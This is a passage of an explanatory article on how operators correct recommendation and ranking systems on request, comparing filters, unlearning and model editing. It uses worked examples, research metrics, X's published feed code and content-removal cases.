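# Correcting learned ranking and recommendation systems on request: filters, unlearning, model editing and their limits

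## How a learned ranking system works and what people ask it to correct

A ranking system is software that selects and orders items for a query or a user. Search engines, social feeds, streaming services and online shops all depend on one. A recommender is a ranking system that works from records of the user's past behavior, without a typed query. In large services, the order comes mostly from a trained model. Engineers collect logs of what people clicked, bought, watched or skipped, and a training program adjusts the model until its predictions fit those logs. No employee decides that a certain wine belongs third on a certain customer's page, so when that customer or a court wants the wine removed, the operator has no written instruction to delete and must find another way to remove it.

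### What a request can mean

Ana, a hypothetical customer of an online shop, has stopped drinking. She bought wine there for years along with kitchen goods, and the front page still shows her red wine. She asks the shop to stop recommending alcohol.

The shop could hide the result, which engineers call suppression, so that no bottle appears on her page whatever the model predicts. It could remove the data behind the result by deleting her wine purchases from the logs and removing their influence from the model trained on them, a process known as unlearning. Or it could change a general tendency of the model, such as recommending alcohol to anyone who once bought some.

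Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. If the shop only hides the bottles, its model still places Ana among the wine buyers, and it may keep recommending decanters to her. If it removes her purchases, it may still recommend wine, because people who buy the same pans as Ana also buy wine. If it recommends alcohol less to all its customers, it may still keep all her purchase records.

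Requests like Ana's appear often in the research on unlearning, usually in the opening paragraph, but the papers tend not to separate removing data from changing what is recommended. *Netflix and Forget*, by Xu, Sun and colleagues, starts with people who break up, miscarry or lose someone close, and whose streaming and shopping recommendations keep reminding them of it. *Forgetting Fast in Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a man whose girlfriend has just left him and who would rather not see Valentine's gifts. Both papers propose methods for removing training data, although these people object to what they see on the screen. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) likewise uses a single sentence to cover both deleting past interactions and asking the system to forget certain types of recommendation. Privacy is a separate reason to remove the data. *Forgetting Fast* also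 cites evidence that a recommendation model can leak sensitive information from its training data, which hiding a bottle of wine from someone's recommendations would not prevent.

Most requests are specific. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises existing tests for misrepresenting the data that people want removed. Real cases often involve a particular kind of content, such as sensitive items or spammers' activity, rather than a random sample of the log.

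### From the log to the page and back

The cycle starts with logged behaviour. Each time Ana opens the shop's page, the shop logs what it showed her and what she clicked, bought or passed over. A training run then fits the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the logs of all customers together.

On Ana's next visit, the trained system selects items in stages, because scoring the whole catalogue with the most accurate model would take too long. Candidate retrieval first narrows the catalogue, which may hold millions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower, more accurate model then scores each of these. Further rules turn the scores into a final ordering, for example by spreading out items from the same seller. Filters remove items that must not appear, and many systems apply them at more than one stage. Ana sees the remaining items, and the system logs her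 response for use in the next training run.

So a correction at any stage also changes the data collected later. If a wine never reaches the page, whatever replaces it collects the clicks instead. But if a filter hides the wine while the old purchases stay in the log, the next model will learn Ana's taste for wine again, and the wine will return when someone removes the filter.

### Embeddings and the inner-product score

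Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which bases each user's recommendations on patterns in what many users chose. The data form a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty, because each user has tried only a small fraction of the catalogue, and the model has to fill them in. The classic method, matrix completion, gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. The score for a user and an item is the inner product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

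score(user, item) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Here u is the user's embedding, v is the item's, and d is how many numbers each contains. Xu and colleagues describe models of this family as "simple but widely deployed". Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers, and individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The invented example below uses two numbers to show the mechanism. Ana's embedding is (2, 1), and another customer, Ben, has (1, 2). Red wine's embedding is (3, 1), so Ana's score for it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

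| Item | Ana now | Ben now | Ana, after wine moves to (0, 1) | Ben, after wine moves to (0, 1) | Ana, after she moves to (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta pot (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running shoes (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the shop wants to lower Ana's score for wine from 7 to 1 by changing the model. No single parameter holds the 7, because the model computes it as the product of her embedding and the wine's. Changing the wine's embedding to (0, 1) gives Ana the right score, but it also lowers Ben's score for wine, his favourite item, from 5 to 2, though he asked for no change. Changing Ana's embedding to (−1, 4) instead leaves Ben's scores alone and keeps her score for the pasta pot at 3, but it moves running shoes from last place to first in her ranking. Changes like these, to results that nobody asked to change, are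 called spillover.

Choosing different numbers would not help. To alter one of Ana's scores and no other, the change in her embedding would have to be at right angles to the embedding of every other item. In two dimensions, two other items that point in different directions, here the pot and the shoes, rule out every change except zero. Longer embeddings allow more changes, but catalogues have far more items than embeddings have numbers. A shop with a million users, 100,000 items and 64 numbers in each embedding has about 70 million parameters and 100 billion scores, or about 1,400 scores per parameter. Many models add a number for each item's general popularity, which is also shared by all users.

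Even without that parameter, the shop can keep wine off Ana's page by writing a rule outside the model, because the model is only one part of the ranking system. Engineers call such a rule an override, and they can make it as narrow as they like.

Training explains why the data are hard to get out again. When the training program uses squared error, each logged event nudges the item's embedding along the user's:

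new v = v + η × (target − u · v) × u

The factor η sets the size of the step. Suppose a new corkscrew starts at (0, 0), the target for a purchase is 10 and η is 0.1. When Ana buys the corkscrew, its embedding moves to 0.1 × 10 × (2, 1) = (2, 1). Her score for it is now 5. Ben's is 4, which ranks the corkscrew above his pasta pot, though he has never seen the corkscrew. This is collaborative filtering, and it is useful to Ben. But if the shop later deletes the record of Ana's purchase, the corkscrew's embedding stays at (2, 1), and the shop keeps making the recommendations that follow from it. By then, further training steps will also have changed the embeddings of other customers who bought the corkscrew because the shop recommended it.

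### X's feed as a working example

Operators rarely publish how their ranking systems work. The fullest recent exception is X, formerly Twitter, which released code for its "For You" feed in the GitHub repository xai-org/x-algorithm in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August. The feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow.

Posts from strangers come mainly from the kind of retrieval model just described. X (2026) describes two neural networks in the repository's README. One turns the user's features and history into an embedding, and the other does the same for posts. The system then fetches the posts whose embeddings have the highest inner products with the user's. X also looks up embeddings through hash functions, which assign each identifier to rows of a table of limited size. Different identifiers can be assigned to the same row,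 so even an embedding need not belong wholly to one user or item.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, reports that X represents a user by combining a stored, learned embedding with their recent activity when it matches them to posts. A change in someone's habits on X should therefore shift their pool of candidate posts, but the model also uses the stored embedding. According to the same walk-through, a few thousand candidates enter the ranking, 50 survive it, and about 35 reach the screen. The ranking keeps more posts than are shown because the final filters will remove some.

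For scoring X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which it adapted from Grok-1, a model by its sister company xAI. The transformer reads the user's history and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The README of May lists 15 such actions, and the August code has about 60 predictions. A weighted sum then turns them into one score. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports the coefficients that X published in August, among them these:

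| Predicted action | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The coefficients multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. Many readers of the code missed this, and soon after the release a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving the other actions aside, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. If a second user's chance of reporting it is 0.1% and the other chances are the same, the post scores −0.134 and falls to the bottom of that user's ranking. Reports need a large coefficient to matter at all because, as Antipov notes,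 X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like.

Someone who wants a certain post to rank lower for a certain user has the same difficulty as Ana's shop, because the coefficients apply to all posts and the transformer's parameters serve all users. However, the transformer is designed so that candidates cannot influence one another inside it, so withdrawing one post does not change the model's scores for the others.

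### The rules around the model

X states in the README that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. The sentence was still there on 14 August, when Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) examined the repository. The claim is defensible if read narrowly, because X explains further down that it means the judgment of relevance, which it leaves to the transformer instead of to inputs that engineers design by hand. But X also describes many hand-written components around the transformer.

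Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors and posts containing words the user has muted. After scoring, more filters remove deleted posts, spam, gore and surplus branches of the same conversation. Between these two rounds of filtering, X adjusts the scores by fixed rules. One rule lowers the scores of an author's later posts in the same feed. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than a quarter. These figures from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of earlier posts by the same author. Another rule multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from outside the user's network and for replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. The post that scored 0.077 would drop to 0.057 if its author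 were outside the user's network, and to 0.036 if it were also that author's second post in the feed.

Other rules favour some authors. X can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, and it raises the reply coefficient from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. A filter for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law, and the programmers copied the statute into a comment above the code. In the code that handles spam replies, Onyx Digital Intelligence found a rule that sets a reply's score to zero, and exemptions for government accounts and accounts with a high internal reputation score.

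These rules matter more to anyone with a request than the README's sentence suggests, because X can use them to change a result today without retraining anything. It did so with the Brazilian filter because of a law. A rule's effect on a post's audience is harder to predict than its effect on the post's score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. Scores affect reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, so the gain could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post.

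### What X has not published

PPC Land (2026) found no coefficients, training data or trained model in the January release, and nothing on advertising, which Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to include. X said it had left the coefficients out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X had published the equivalent figures three years earlier. In May it added code for placing advertisements and a small trained model that outsiders can run, with two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. The August release included the coefficients, much of the filtering code and the code that trains the ranking model, with synthetic data to try it on.

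X provides synthetic data instead of its real logs, and it has not released the trained parameters of the larger model that ranks the live feed. It also withheld the instructions for the language model that looks for spam replies, to make the system harder to game. Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the published code.

These gaps affect the three aims differently. An outsider can now read the code to see whether X has a rule that would hide a given kind of post, but cannot check whether the live model is still influenced by a deleted account without the model's parameters, and probably the logs as well. General tendencies are harder to read from the code than they used to be. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, recalled that earlier versions visibly gave Musk's posts special treatment.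 He argued that any such preference would now be inside the trained model, which may have learned to favour angry content simply because it draws replies. He inferred this from the design, and testing it would require measurements of the live feed.

X says it wants people to be able to find out "why they see particular content", in a statement reproduced by Social Media Today. Under the Hood, the tool it released in August, covers only part of that. It lets people who posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X attached any labels to their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch piece excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Authors can discover a spam label this way, but if their unlabeled posts rank low because the model predicts few replies, the file won't show that.

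## Turning a complaint into a testable instruction

Two engineers at the shop could carry out Ana's request to "stop recommending alcohol" in quite different ways and both report success. Someone has to write down what counts as a successful correction before they choose between a filter, a deletion and a change to the model.

### What the complaint leaves open

The shop has to decide which products count as alcohol. It can start with its own categories, but liqueur chocolates may be filed under confectionery, and only Ana knows whether she wants to see alcohol-free beer. Researchers have the same difficulty. In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who no longer wanted hair-loss products or guns, and identified both groups of items by their categories in Amazon's data. For toy weapons, they matched keywords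 such as "gun", "sword" and "knife". Such a list would wrongly include a plastic knife from a play kitchen and miss a toy crossbow.

Someone also has to decide whether the instruction covers other listings of the same product. The same wine may be on sale as a single bottle, as a case of six and from another seller. Each listing can have its own embedding, so lowering one in the ranking may not lower the others. New products arrive every week, so a fixed list of bottles goes out of date faster than a category.

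The shop also has to decide where the correction applies. The front page, the strip of related products beside an item and the marketing emails may come from different models. If Ana searches for "white wine for risotto", she presumably wants to see wine. Some recommenders also use a customer's past purchases each time they make a recommendation. With such a system, the shop would have to remove the wine from that history as well as from the training logs.

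The deadline for a correction depends on the method used to make it. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning in recommender systems, reports interviews with senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. At these companies, a deletion request took effect in the model only after the next weekly or monthly retraining, which could itself take a day. A month is a long wait for someone with an addiction, so *ERASE* processes requests from such users immediately, one user at a time. It removes spam in batches of 256 fake users, because spam filters tend to find many fake accounts together and no privacy right sets a time limit. Both kinds of deletion are much smaller than those in older benchmarks, which removed up to 5% of the data at once. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems*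 calculates that 5% would mean 650,000 customers for the online shop Bol.

Nobody has settled how much change elsewhere is acceptable. Lubitzsch and colleagues found no general threshold in the literature and suggested a margin of about 1% from a retrained model. In a later paper on Amazon data, they required 95% of the retrained model's NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Both figures are the researchers' own choices and apply to averages. If kettles and pans made up 5% of a shop's recommendations, it could ruin all of them and still keep 95% of its average quality.

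The table applies these points to Ana and to an invented spam campaign in which a seller uses fake accounts to promote a blender. The deadlines and limits are examples.

| | Ana's request | The spam campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The shop's alcohol category, including products added later, plus liqueur chocolates | The promoted blender |
| Whose results | Ana's account | All customers |
| Surfaces | Front page, related products and emails, but not searches for a drink by name | Every ranking trained on the affected logs, including search |
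| Copies and similar items | Other listings and pack sizes count, and so does alcohol-free beer if Ana says so; decanters do not | Other listings count if the fake accounts promoted them; rival blenders must not fall |
| Deadline | Off the page today; purchases out of the model at the next retraining, if she wants that too | The next weekly retraining |
| Change elsewhere | None for other customers; for Ana, only the products that fill the gaps | At least 95% of retrained quality, both overall and among blenders |
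| Test | No alcohol in any position she can reach | The blender appears about as often as in a model trained without the fake accounts |

### Accuracy, collaboration and prudence

Lai, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Better Late Than Never*, proposed three measures for corrections of this kind. Their subject is model editing, which means changing a trained model so that chosen outputs change and the others stay. They sort pairs of a user and an item into three groups. L contains the listed pairs, which an operator collects from complaints, internal tests and regulators. S contains similar errors that nobody has listed, and O contains all other pairs. If r is an item's rank for a user before the edit, r′ its rank afterwards and k the number of items shown, the measures are:

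editing accuracy = (pairs in L with r′ > k) / (all pairs in L)

editing collaboration = [(pairs in S with r ≤ k and r′ > k) + (pairs in S with r > k and r′ > r)] / (all pairs in S)

editing prudence = (pairs in O with r ≤ k and r′ ≤ k) / (pairs in O with r ≤ k or r′ ≤ k)

Accuracy is the share of listed pairs that end up outside the top k. Collaboration gives credit for an unlisted error that leaves the top k or, if it was already outside, falls further. Prudence is the overlap between the old and new results among pairs that nobody wanted to change. (The published formula for prudence has < k instead of ≤ k, which would leave out the last visible position.)

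Suppose the shop sells eight products and shows four. Ana has complained about red and white wine, and the shop edits its model.

| Rank | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red wine | Pasta pot | Red wine | Red wine |
| 2 | Pasta pot | Frying pan | Beer | Pasta pot |
| 3 | Gin | Gin | Pasta pot | Kettle |
| 4 | White wine | Kettle | Kettle | Frying pan |
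| 5 | Frying pan | Red wine | Frying pan | Beer |
| 6 | Beer | Toaster | Gin | Gin |
| 7 | Kettle | White wine | White wine | White wine |
| 8 | Toaster | Beer | Toaster | Toaster |

Both wines have left Ana's top four, so editing accuracy is 2/2, or 100%. Of the two unlisted errors, gin is still third and counts as a failure, while beer has dropped from sixth to eighth and counts as a success, so editing collaboration is 1/2, or 50%.

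The prudence score excludes Ana's four drinks. Of her other products, the page showed only the pasta pot before the edit and now shows the pot, the pan and the kettle, so one of the three appears both before and after. Ben's page lost the beer and gained a frying pan, so three of the five products shown across both versions appear in both. The score is therefore (1 + 3) / (3 + 5), or 50%.

Even a perfect filter can score poorly on prudence. Such a filter would give Ana the pot, the pan, the kettle and the toaster and leave Ben's page alone. Its prudence would be 5/8, or 62.5%, because the products that replace Ana's drinks count as unwanted change. The penalty shrinks with more customers. If the calculation included 1,000 people whose pages stayed the same, the filter would score 99.9%. A shop could also avoid the penalty by measuring prudence only on customers who didn't request a change.

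Collaboration can also overstate an edit's success, but in a different way, because it counts changes the user never sees. Ana never saw the beer in sixth place, so its fall to eighth did nothing for her. An edit that only shuffled the lower ranks could also raise the score, since it would push many unlisted errors down by chance. Lai and colleagues guard against some of this by combining collaboration and prudence in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. One method they tested reached 82% on collaboration in one setting, but its prudence was 0.1%, so its combined score was 0.2%.

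Deciding what belongs in S is harder. In their experiments, Lai and colleagues gave each method ten listed pairs and treated all the remaining negative feedback in the dataset as the similar errors. Depending on the dataset, this feedback was low ratings, clicks on a dislike button, or videos that a user had seen in a list but not opened. A method could therefore score better by lowering a video that another user had ignored, whether or not it resembled any of the ten. For Ana, the shop can do better by taking S from its specification. It may then hardly need an edit because, as the paper concedes, an operator with a complete list of errors could simply write a rule.

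*ERASE* has a stricter measure for requests like Ana's:

Sensitive@k = (requesting users with at least one sensitive item in their top k) / (all requesting users)

By this measure the edit in the example failed completely. Ana is the only requesting user and her page still shows gin, so Sensitive@4 is 100%, even though editing accuracy is also 100%. The choice of k matters too, because a page with no bottles in the first ten places may have one in the eleventh, which Ana can reach by scrolling.

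### Deleting the purchases may leave the wine on the page

None of these measures depends on whether the shop has deleted Ana's data. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* lists separate criteria for unlearning, which are completeness (how fully the data's influence is removed), efficiency (how many resources that takes) and model utility (how good the recommendations still are). A shop could do well on all three and still show Ana wine. Lai and colleagues likewise argue that methods built to remove the influence of data are poorly suited to strictly removing a recommendation.

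Lubitzsch and colleagues measured the difference in their Amazon experiments. They were testing a new unlearning method, but the figures relevant to Ana come from the retrained reference they compared it with. This is a model trained from scratch on the remaining data, the usual standard for unlearning. In each run, 12 to 14 users asked for the deletion of their interactions with an unwanted category, and all their other interactions stayed. The table shows how often a user's top ten contained at least one item from the category, with standard deviations over five runs for the requesting users.

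| Unwanted category | Requesting users, before | Requesting users, after retraining | Other users, before | Other users, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair-loss products | 14.9% (± 7.1) | 16.2% (± 10.0) | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Toy weapons | 16.2% (± 13.0) | 18.1% (± 9.2) | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Guns and rifles | 49.8% (± 17.3) | 29.3% (± 9.4) | 2.2% | 1.4% |

For hair-loss products, full retraining without the interactions did not lower the rate. The rate rose from 14.9% to 16.2%, but this does not show that deletion made things worse. In a group of 13, one person accounts for almost eight percentage points, and the rise amounts to about one extra user across all five runs. With groups this small, a modest benefit could also go undetected.

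Lubitzsch and colleagues attribute the result for hair-loss products and toy weapons to the small number of requests. The beauty dataset has 198,502 interactions, and the forget set, the data to be removed, held about 20 of them. Nearly all of the other customers' purchases of hair-loss products remained, along with whatever else those customers had bought. A new model can learn the same associations from these purchases and apply them to the requesting users, whose remaining histories still resemble those of other buyers. Consistent with this explanation, the requesting users received hair-loss products nearly six times as often as everyone else after retraining, although the training data no longer contained their own interactions with the category. Removing Ana's pans from the training data would have the same result.

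Guns and rifles are an apparent exception, since the rate fell from 49.8% to 29.3% among the users who requested the change, but it also fell by about a third among users who had made no request. Deleting about 30 of 296,337 interactions is unlikely to explain that second fall. Two training runs on almost the same data can produce noticeably different rankings, and this variation may also account for part of the fall among the requesting users.

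The *ERASE* results make it less likely that the finding is a chance result from small groups. In its test on Amazon book reviews, the forget set had roughly 3,000 interactions. After full retraining, 56% to 59% of the requesting users still had a sensitive item in their top 10, depending on the model, and 77% to 78% had one in their top 20. With the best model on Instacart grocery data, the figures were 12% for the top 10 and 37% for the top 20. They were close to zero on the Dunnhumby dataset of retail purchases and on film ratings, perhaps only because the models seldom recommended the sensitive items to anybody.

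*ERASE* nevertheless used the retrained model as the standard for these requests. It scored each method by subtracting the method's Sensitive@k from the retrained model's. On the book data, a method could therefore match the standard while more than three quarters of the requesting users still had a sensitive item in their top 20. In the later paper, Lubitzsch and colleagues dropped this comparison for the requesting users. They call the goal behavioural and measure how often those users still receive the unwanted items, but they keep the retrained model as the reference for everyone else. Measuring how often the unwanted items still appear is the right test for Ana. If she also wants her purchases out of the model for privacy, the shop needs a separate test that uses the retrained model as the reference.

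### Spam, where zero is the wrong target

In the blender case, by contrast, the shop objects to the rank that fake accounts created, not to the product itself. It wants the rank that genuine data would have produced. Some customers should still see the blender.

Lubitzsch and colleagues simulated such campaigns by adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, which meant 226 accounts in the beauty dataset. Each fake history contained the promoted item once, hidden among popular products. A model trained without the fake users still placed the promoted item in the top ten in 0.07% to 0.14% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. The paper therefore measures success as a distance:

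distance = |exposure after the correction − exposure in the retrained model|

Ranking the item too low is also an error, just as leaving it too high is. The size of the error depends on the item's genuine popularity. In one version of the beauty test, the retrained model showed popular targets in 0.44% of cases and unpopular ones in 0.004%. Never showing the target would be almost exactly right for an unpopular item, but it would remove all the recommendations a popular item should have received.

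A target of zero would also give dishonest sellers a new way to harm rivals. Lubitzsch and colleagues point out in *ERASE* that if removing spam pushes down the items it promoted, attackers could submit fake interactions for a product, expecting the operator to remove them later. A seller could then lower the ranking of a rival's blender by promoting it with fake interactions that are easy to detect. If the shop wants to punish a seller who cheated, it can use an override, as a separate decision based on evidence about who ran the accounts.

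The retrained reference is easier to obtain in an experiment than in a live shop. The researchers added the fake users themselves, so they knew exactly which interactions to leave out, and the real users in their data never saw the manipulated rankings. In a live shop, some honest customers will have bought the blender because the spam made it more visible. Their purchases stay in the log after the fake accounts are removed, so a model retrained on the cleaned log may still rank the blender higher than it would have without the campaign.

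## Suppressing a result without changing the model

The shop can take wine off Ana's page today by adding an override and leaving the model unchanged. It can place the override at several points between the catalogue and her screen, and the position affects how quickly the wine disappears, whether Ben loses it too and what replaces it.

| Override | What it guarantees | When it takes effect | What it costs |
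|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the item from the retrieval index | Nobody can get the item from that index | When the deletion reaches every copy of the index | Customers who want the item lose it too |
| Block it before scoring | The chosen customers don't see the listed items | The next time the page loads | A check on every candidate, and fewer candidates to rank |
| Multiply its score by a penalty | A lower score, but the item may still appear | The next time the page loads | Engineers have to tune the penalty |
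| Remove it after ranking | The item doesn't appear, however high its score | The next time the page loads | Empty places, unless the system refills them |
| Match copies by fingerprint | Copies close enough to a known file are caught | At upload for new copies, after a scan for old ones | False matches, and staff to review them |

### From the index to the screen

The retrieval index is the store of items that candidate retrieval searches. An item missing from it cannot become a candidate, so later stages never have to handle it. But a system may draw on several stores, and a deletion has to reach every one that might hold the item. X finds strangers' posts by comparing embeddings and keeps recent posts by followed accounts in a separate store, which receives a message whenever someone creates or deletes a post. In May 2026 it added code for more sources, including one for topics. X also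 checks for deleted posts after ranking, which catches any that the sources still returned.

Deleting an item from the index suits a product that nobody may sell, but not Ana's request, because Ben's wine comes from the same index. Deletion also works only until something puts the item back. Van der Sar reports in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that Google guards against this by accepting copyright complaints about pages it has not yet indexed and blocking those pages in advance. Of the 3.4 billion web addresses reported to Google between early May and 28 November 2026, 1.14 billion were not in its index.

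A filter before scoring can apply to a single user. X filters out posts with a user's muted words or from accounts they have blocked at this stage, and Ana's shop could add a rule that removes alcohol for her. The rule would cover new bottles as soon as staff file them under alcohol, and the model wouldn't have to score them. But the filter can leave too few products to rank. Suppose retrieval fetches 500 products for Ana and 450 of them are bottles, because her embedding still resembles those of wine buyers. The model then has only 50 products to rank, and the pan she would like best may not be among them. The shop could avoid this by applying the rule during retrieval and searching until it has 500 permitted products, but this takes longer.

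A penalty, also called a demotion, is a milder measure that lowers an item's score. Suppose a page shows every item that scores at least 0.45, and the shop multiplies a beer's score by 0.5. The beer disappears for a customer whose score for it drops from 0.80 to 0.40, but stays for one whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.475. A penalty meant to protect people with a drinking problem would therefore fail those who need it most, because the model gives its highest scores to customers who have bought the most beer. Since scores can reach 1, only a multiplier below 0.45 would remove the beer for everyone.

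Many pages have no fixed cut-off and show the ten best items, so the score needed to appear differs from customer to customer. If a customer's tenth-best alternative scores 0.35, the beer still appears at 0.40. Multiplying by a fraction also raises negative scores, which X's weighted sum can produce. Halving a score of −0.134 gives −0.067, which would move the post up. Engineers can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount instead, or by shifting all scores above zero first.

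Removing an item after ranking guarantees that it won't appear, but can leave the list short. If the system picks ten products and a final filter removes one wine, the system has to fetch the eleventh product or rank spares from the start to show ten. If a fifth of Ana's highest-ranked products are wines, filling ten places takes 12 or 13 ranked products on average, and sometimes more. X keeps spare posts for this reason. Because only a few dozen items are left at this stage, the operator can run slower checks than it could on thousands of candidates.

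### Recognising copies

All these overrides depend on identifying the item to act on. If a seller uploads a banned picture again, the system gives it a new identifier, and a rule that lists the old one has no effect. A rule can instead match the picture's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file itself. Some fingerprints match only identical files, so changing a single pixel defeats them, but others tolerate small changes. A simple method of the tolerant kind shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 cells and records whether each cell is lighter or darker than the average, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. A resized or slightly recoloured copy has nearly the same code, and the operator decides how many digits may differ in a match.

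A looser limit on how many digits may differ catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that aren't banned. A shop with 10,000 banned pictures and a million uploads a day would make 10 billion comparisons a day. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, a limit of 8 differing digits would produce about three false matches a day, and a limit of 12 would produce about 2,300. Real pictures would probably produce more false matches, because many product photographs show a single object on a white background. Even a perfect fingerprint can match only copies of the same picture, so a new photograph of the same product would pass.

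### Raising chosen posts by hand

Overrides can also promote items, since a multiplier above one raises a score. In February 2023 Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all* reported that Twitter had let all of Musk's posts bypass its filters and had boosted them by a factor of 1,000. Musk had noticed that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. Musk called the article "bogus" (Mollman, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*, 2023). In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), he said that his likes and views over six months disproved the claim, though he mentioned a brief bug.

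Data that a Queensland University of Technology researcher collected from Twitter appear to support the claim that his reach was inflated (Nickels, 2023, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*). But a jump in reach would look much the same whether engineers or a bug caused it, so the factor of 1,000 still rests on Platformer's reporting.

TikTok has confirmed that its staff promote chosen videos, a practice known inside the company as heating. It said that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that heated videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in its For You feeds, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* (2023). An internal document obtained by Forbes gave a much larger figure, 1% to 2% of daily video views, as quoted in Deseret News' *TikTok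 employees can control what goes viral through heating button*.

Both figures could be right. If TikTok was counting distinct videos, 0.002% of them would account for 1% to 2% of views, provided each drew 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures may also cover different countries or periods. Either way, TikTok's employees could pick out a single video and change how many people saw it.

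### When every unwanted pair is known

The main argument for overrides is that they can block specific results without disturbing the rest of the ranking. If the shop has a complete list of the customer-product pairs it must not show, it can go down the model's ranking for each customer, skip the products listed for that customer and stop when the page is full. No listed pair can appear, pages for customers with no listed pairs stay the same, and Ana's remaining products keep their order. Changing the model can't guarantee all this, because changing Ana's embedding or the wine's also alters other scores.

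Lai and colleagues accept this argument and justify editing by the difficulty of obtaining such a list.

The list takes little space to store. If a million customers each blocked 100 products and every entry took 16 bytes, the list would take up 1.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. A rule for a whole category needs only one entry per customer.

For requests like Ana's, a filter can also do better than retraining. In the Amazon experiments by Lubitzsch and colleagues, between 16% and 29% of the users who made requests still had an unwanted item in their top ten after full retraining. A filter on the same categories would have reduced that to zero, though partly because the same labels would define both the filter and the measure. The researchers compared only methods that change the model, so their results don't show how a filter would affect the rest of the list.

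A filter can suppress everything a user wants hidden only if someone can list all of it. Ana can draw up a complete or nearly complete list because the shop already has a category for alcohol. Someone who has had a miscarriage may be upset by a pram, a film about a birth or an advertisement for a family car, and neither she nor the operator could name all such items in advance. An edit to the model that generalises from a few examples could help her, provided that it generalises to the right items.

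The spam campaign is difficult for a different reason. Some customers should still see the promoted blender, and the shop can't list the unwanted pairs without knowing which customers those are. To find out, it would need a model trained without the fake accounts, and if it had that model, it would use it instead of the list.

### What a rule misses

In practice, lists of blocked items miss some, such as another seller's listing of the same wine. Blocking the word "wine" would cover that listing, but it would also hide wine vinegar and wine glasses. Hiding items that nobody objected to is called overblocking. Narrowing the rule reduces overblocking but usually lets more unwanted items through.

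Publishers of pirated goods can also create new addresses faster than lists grow. In 2026 copyright holders reported about 84 million addresses on each of three domains belonging to Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Google removed 90% to 97% of them, according to Van der Sar. But each removal applied to one address, so copyright holders had to report the library's pages on every domain separately. By 28 November Google had received reports of 21.3 billion addresses since it began publishing figures.

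Lubitzsch and colleagues object to filtering because it leaves the model's preferences in place, even when the list is complete. The shop fills the empty places with the model's next choices for a wine buyer, so Ana may get decanters instead of bottles. If the rule stopped working, the wine would come back, perhaps without anyone at the shop noticing.

### Delisting in Europe

The best-documented use of overrides on request is the removal of search results about people in Europe. In 2009 Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, asked Google to remove a link to a 1998 newspaper article about the forced sale of his property to cover social security debts, which he had long since paid. Google refused, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the case in May 2014 as *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*.

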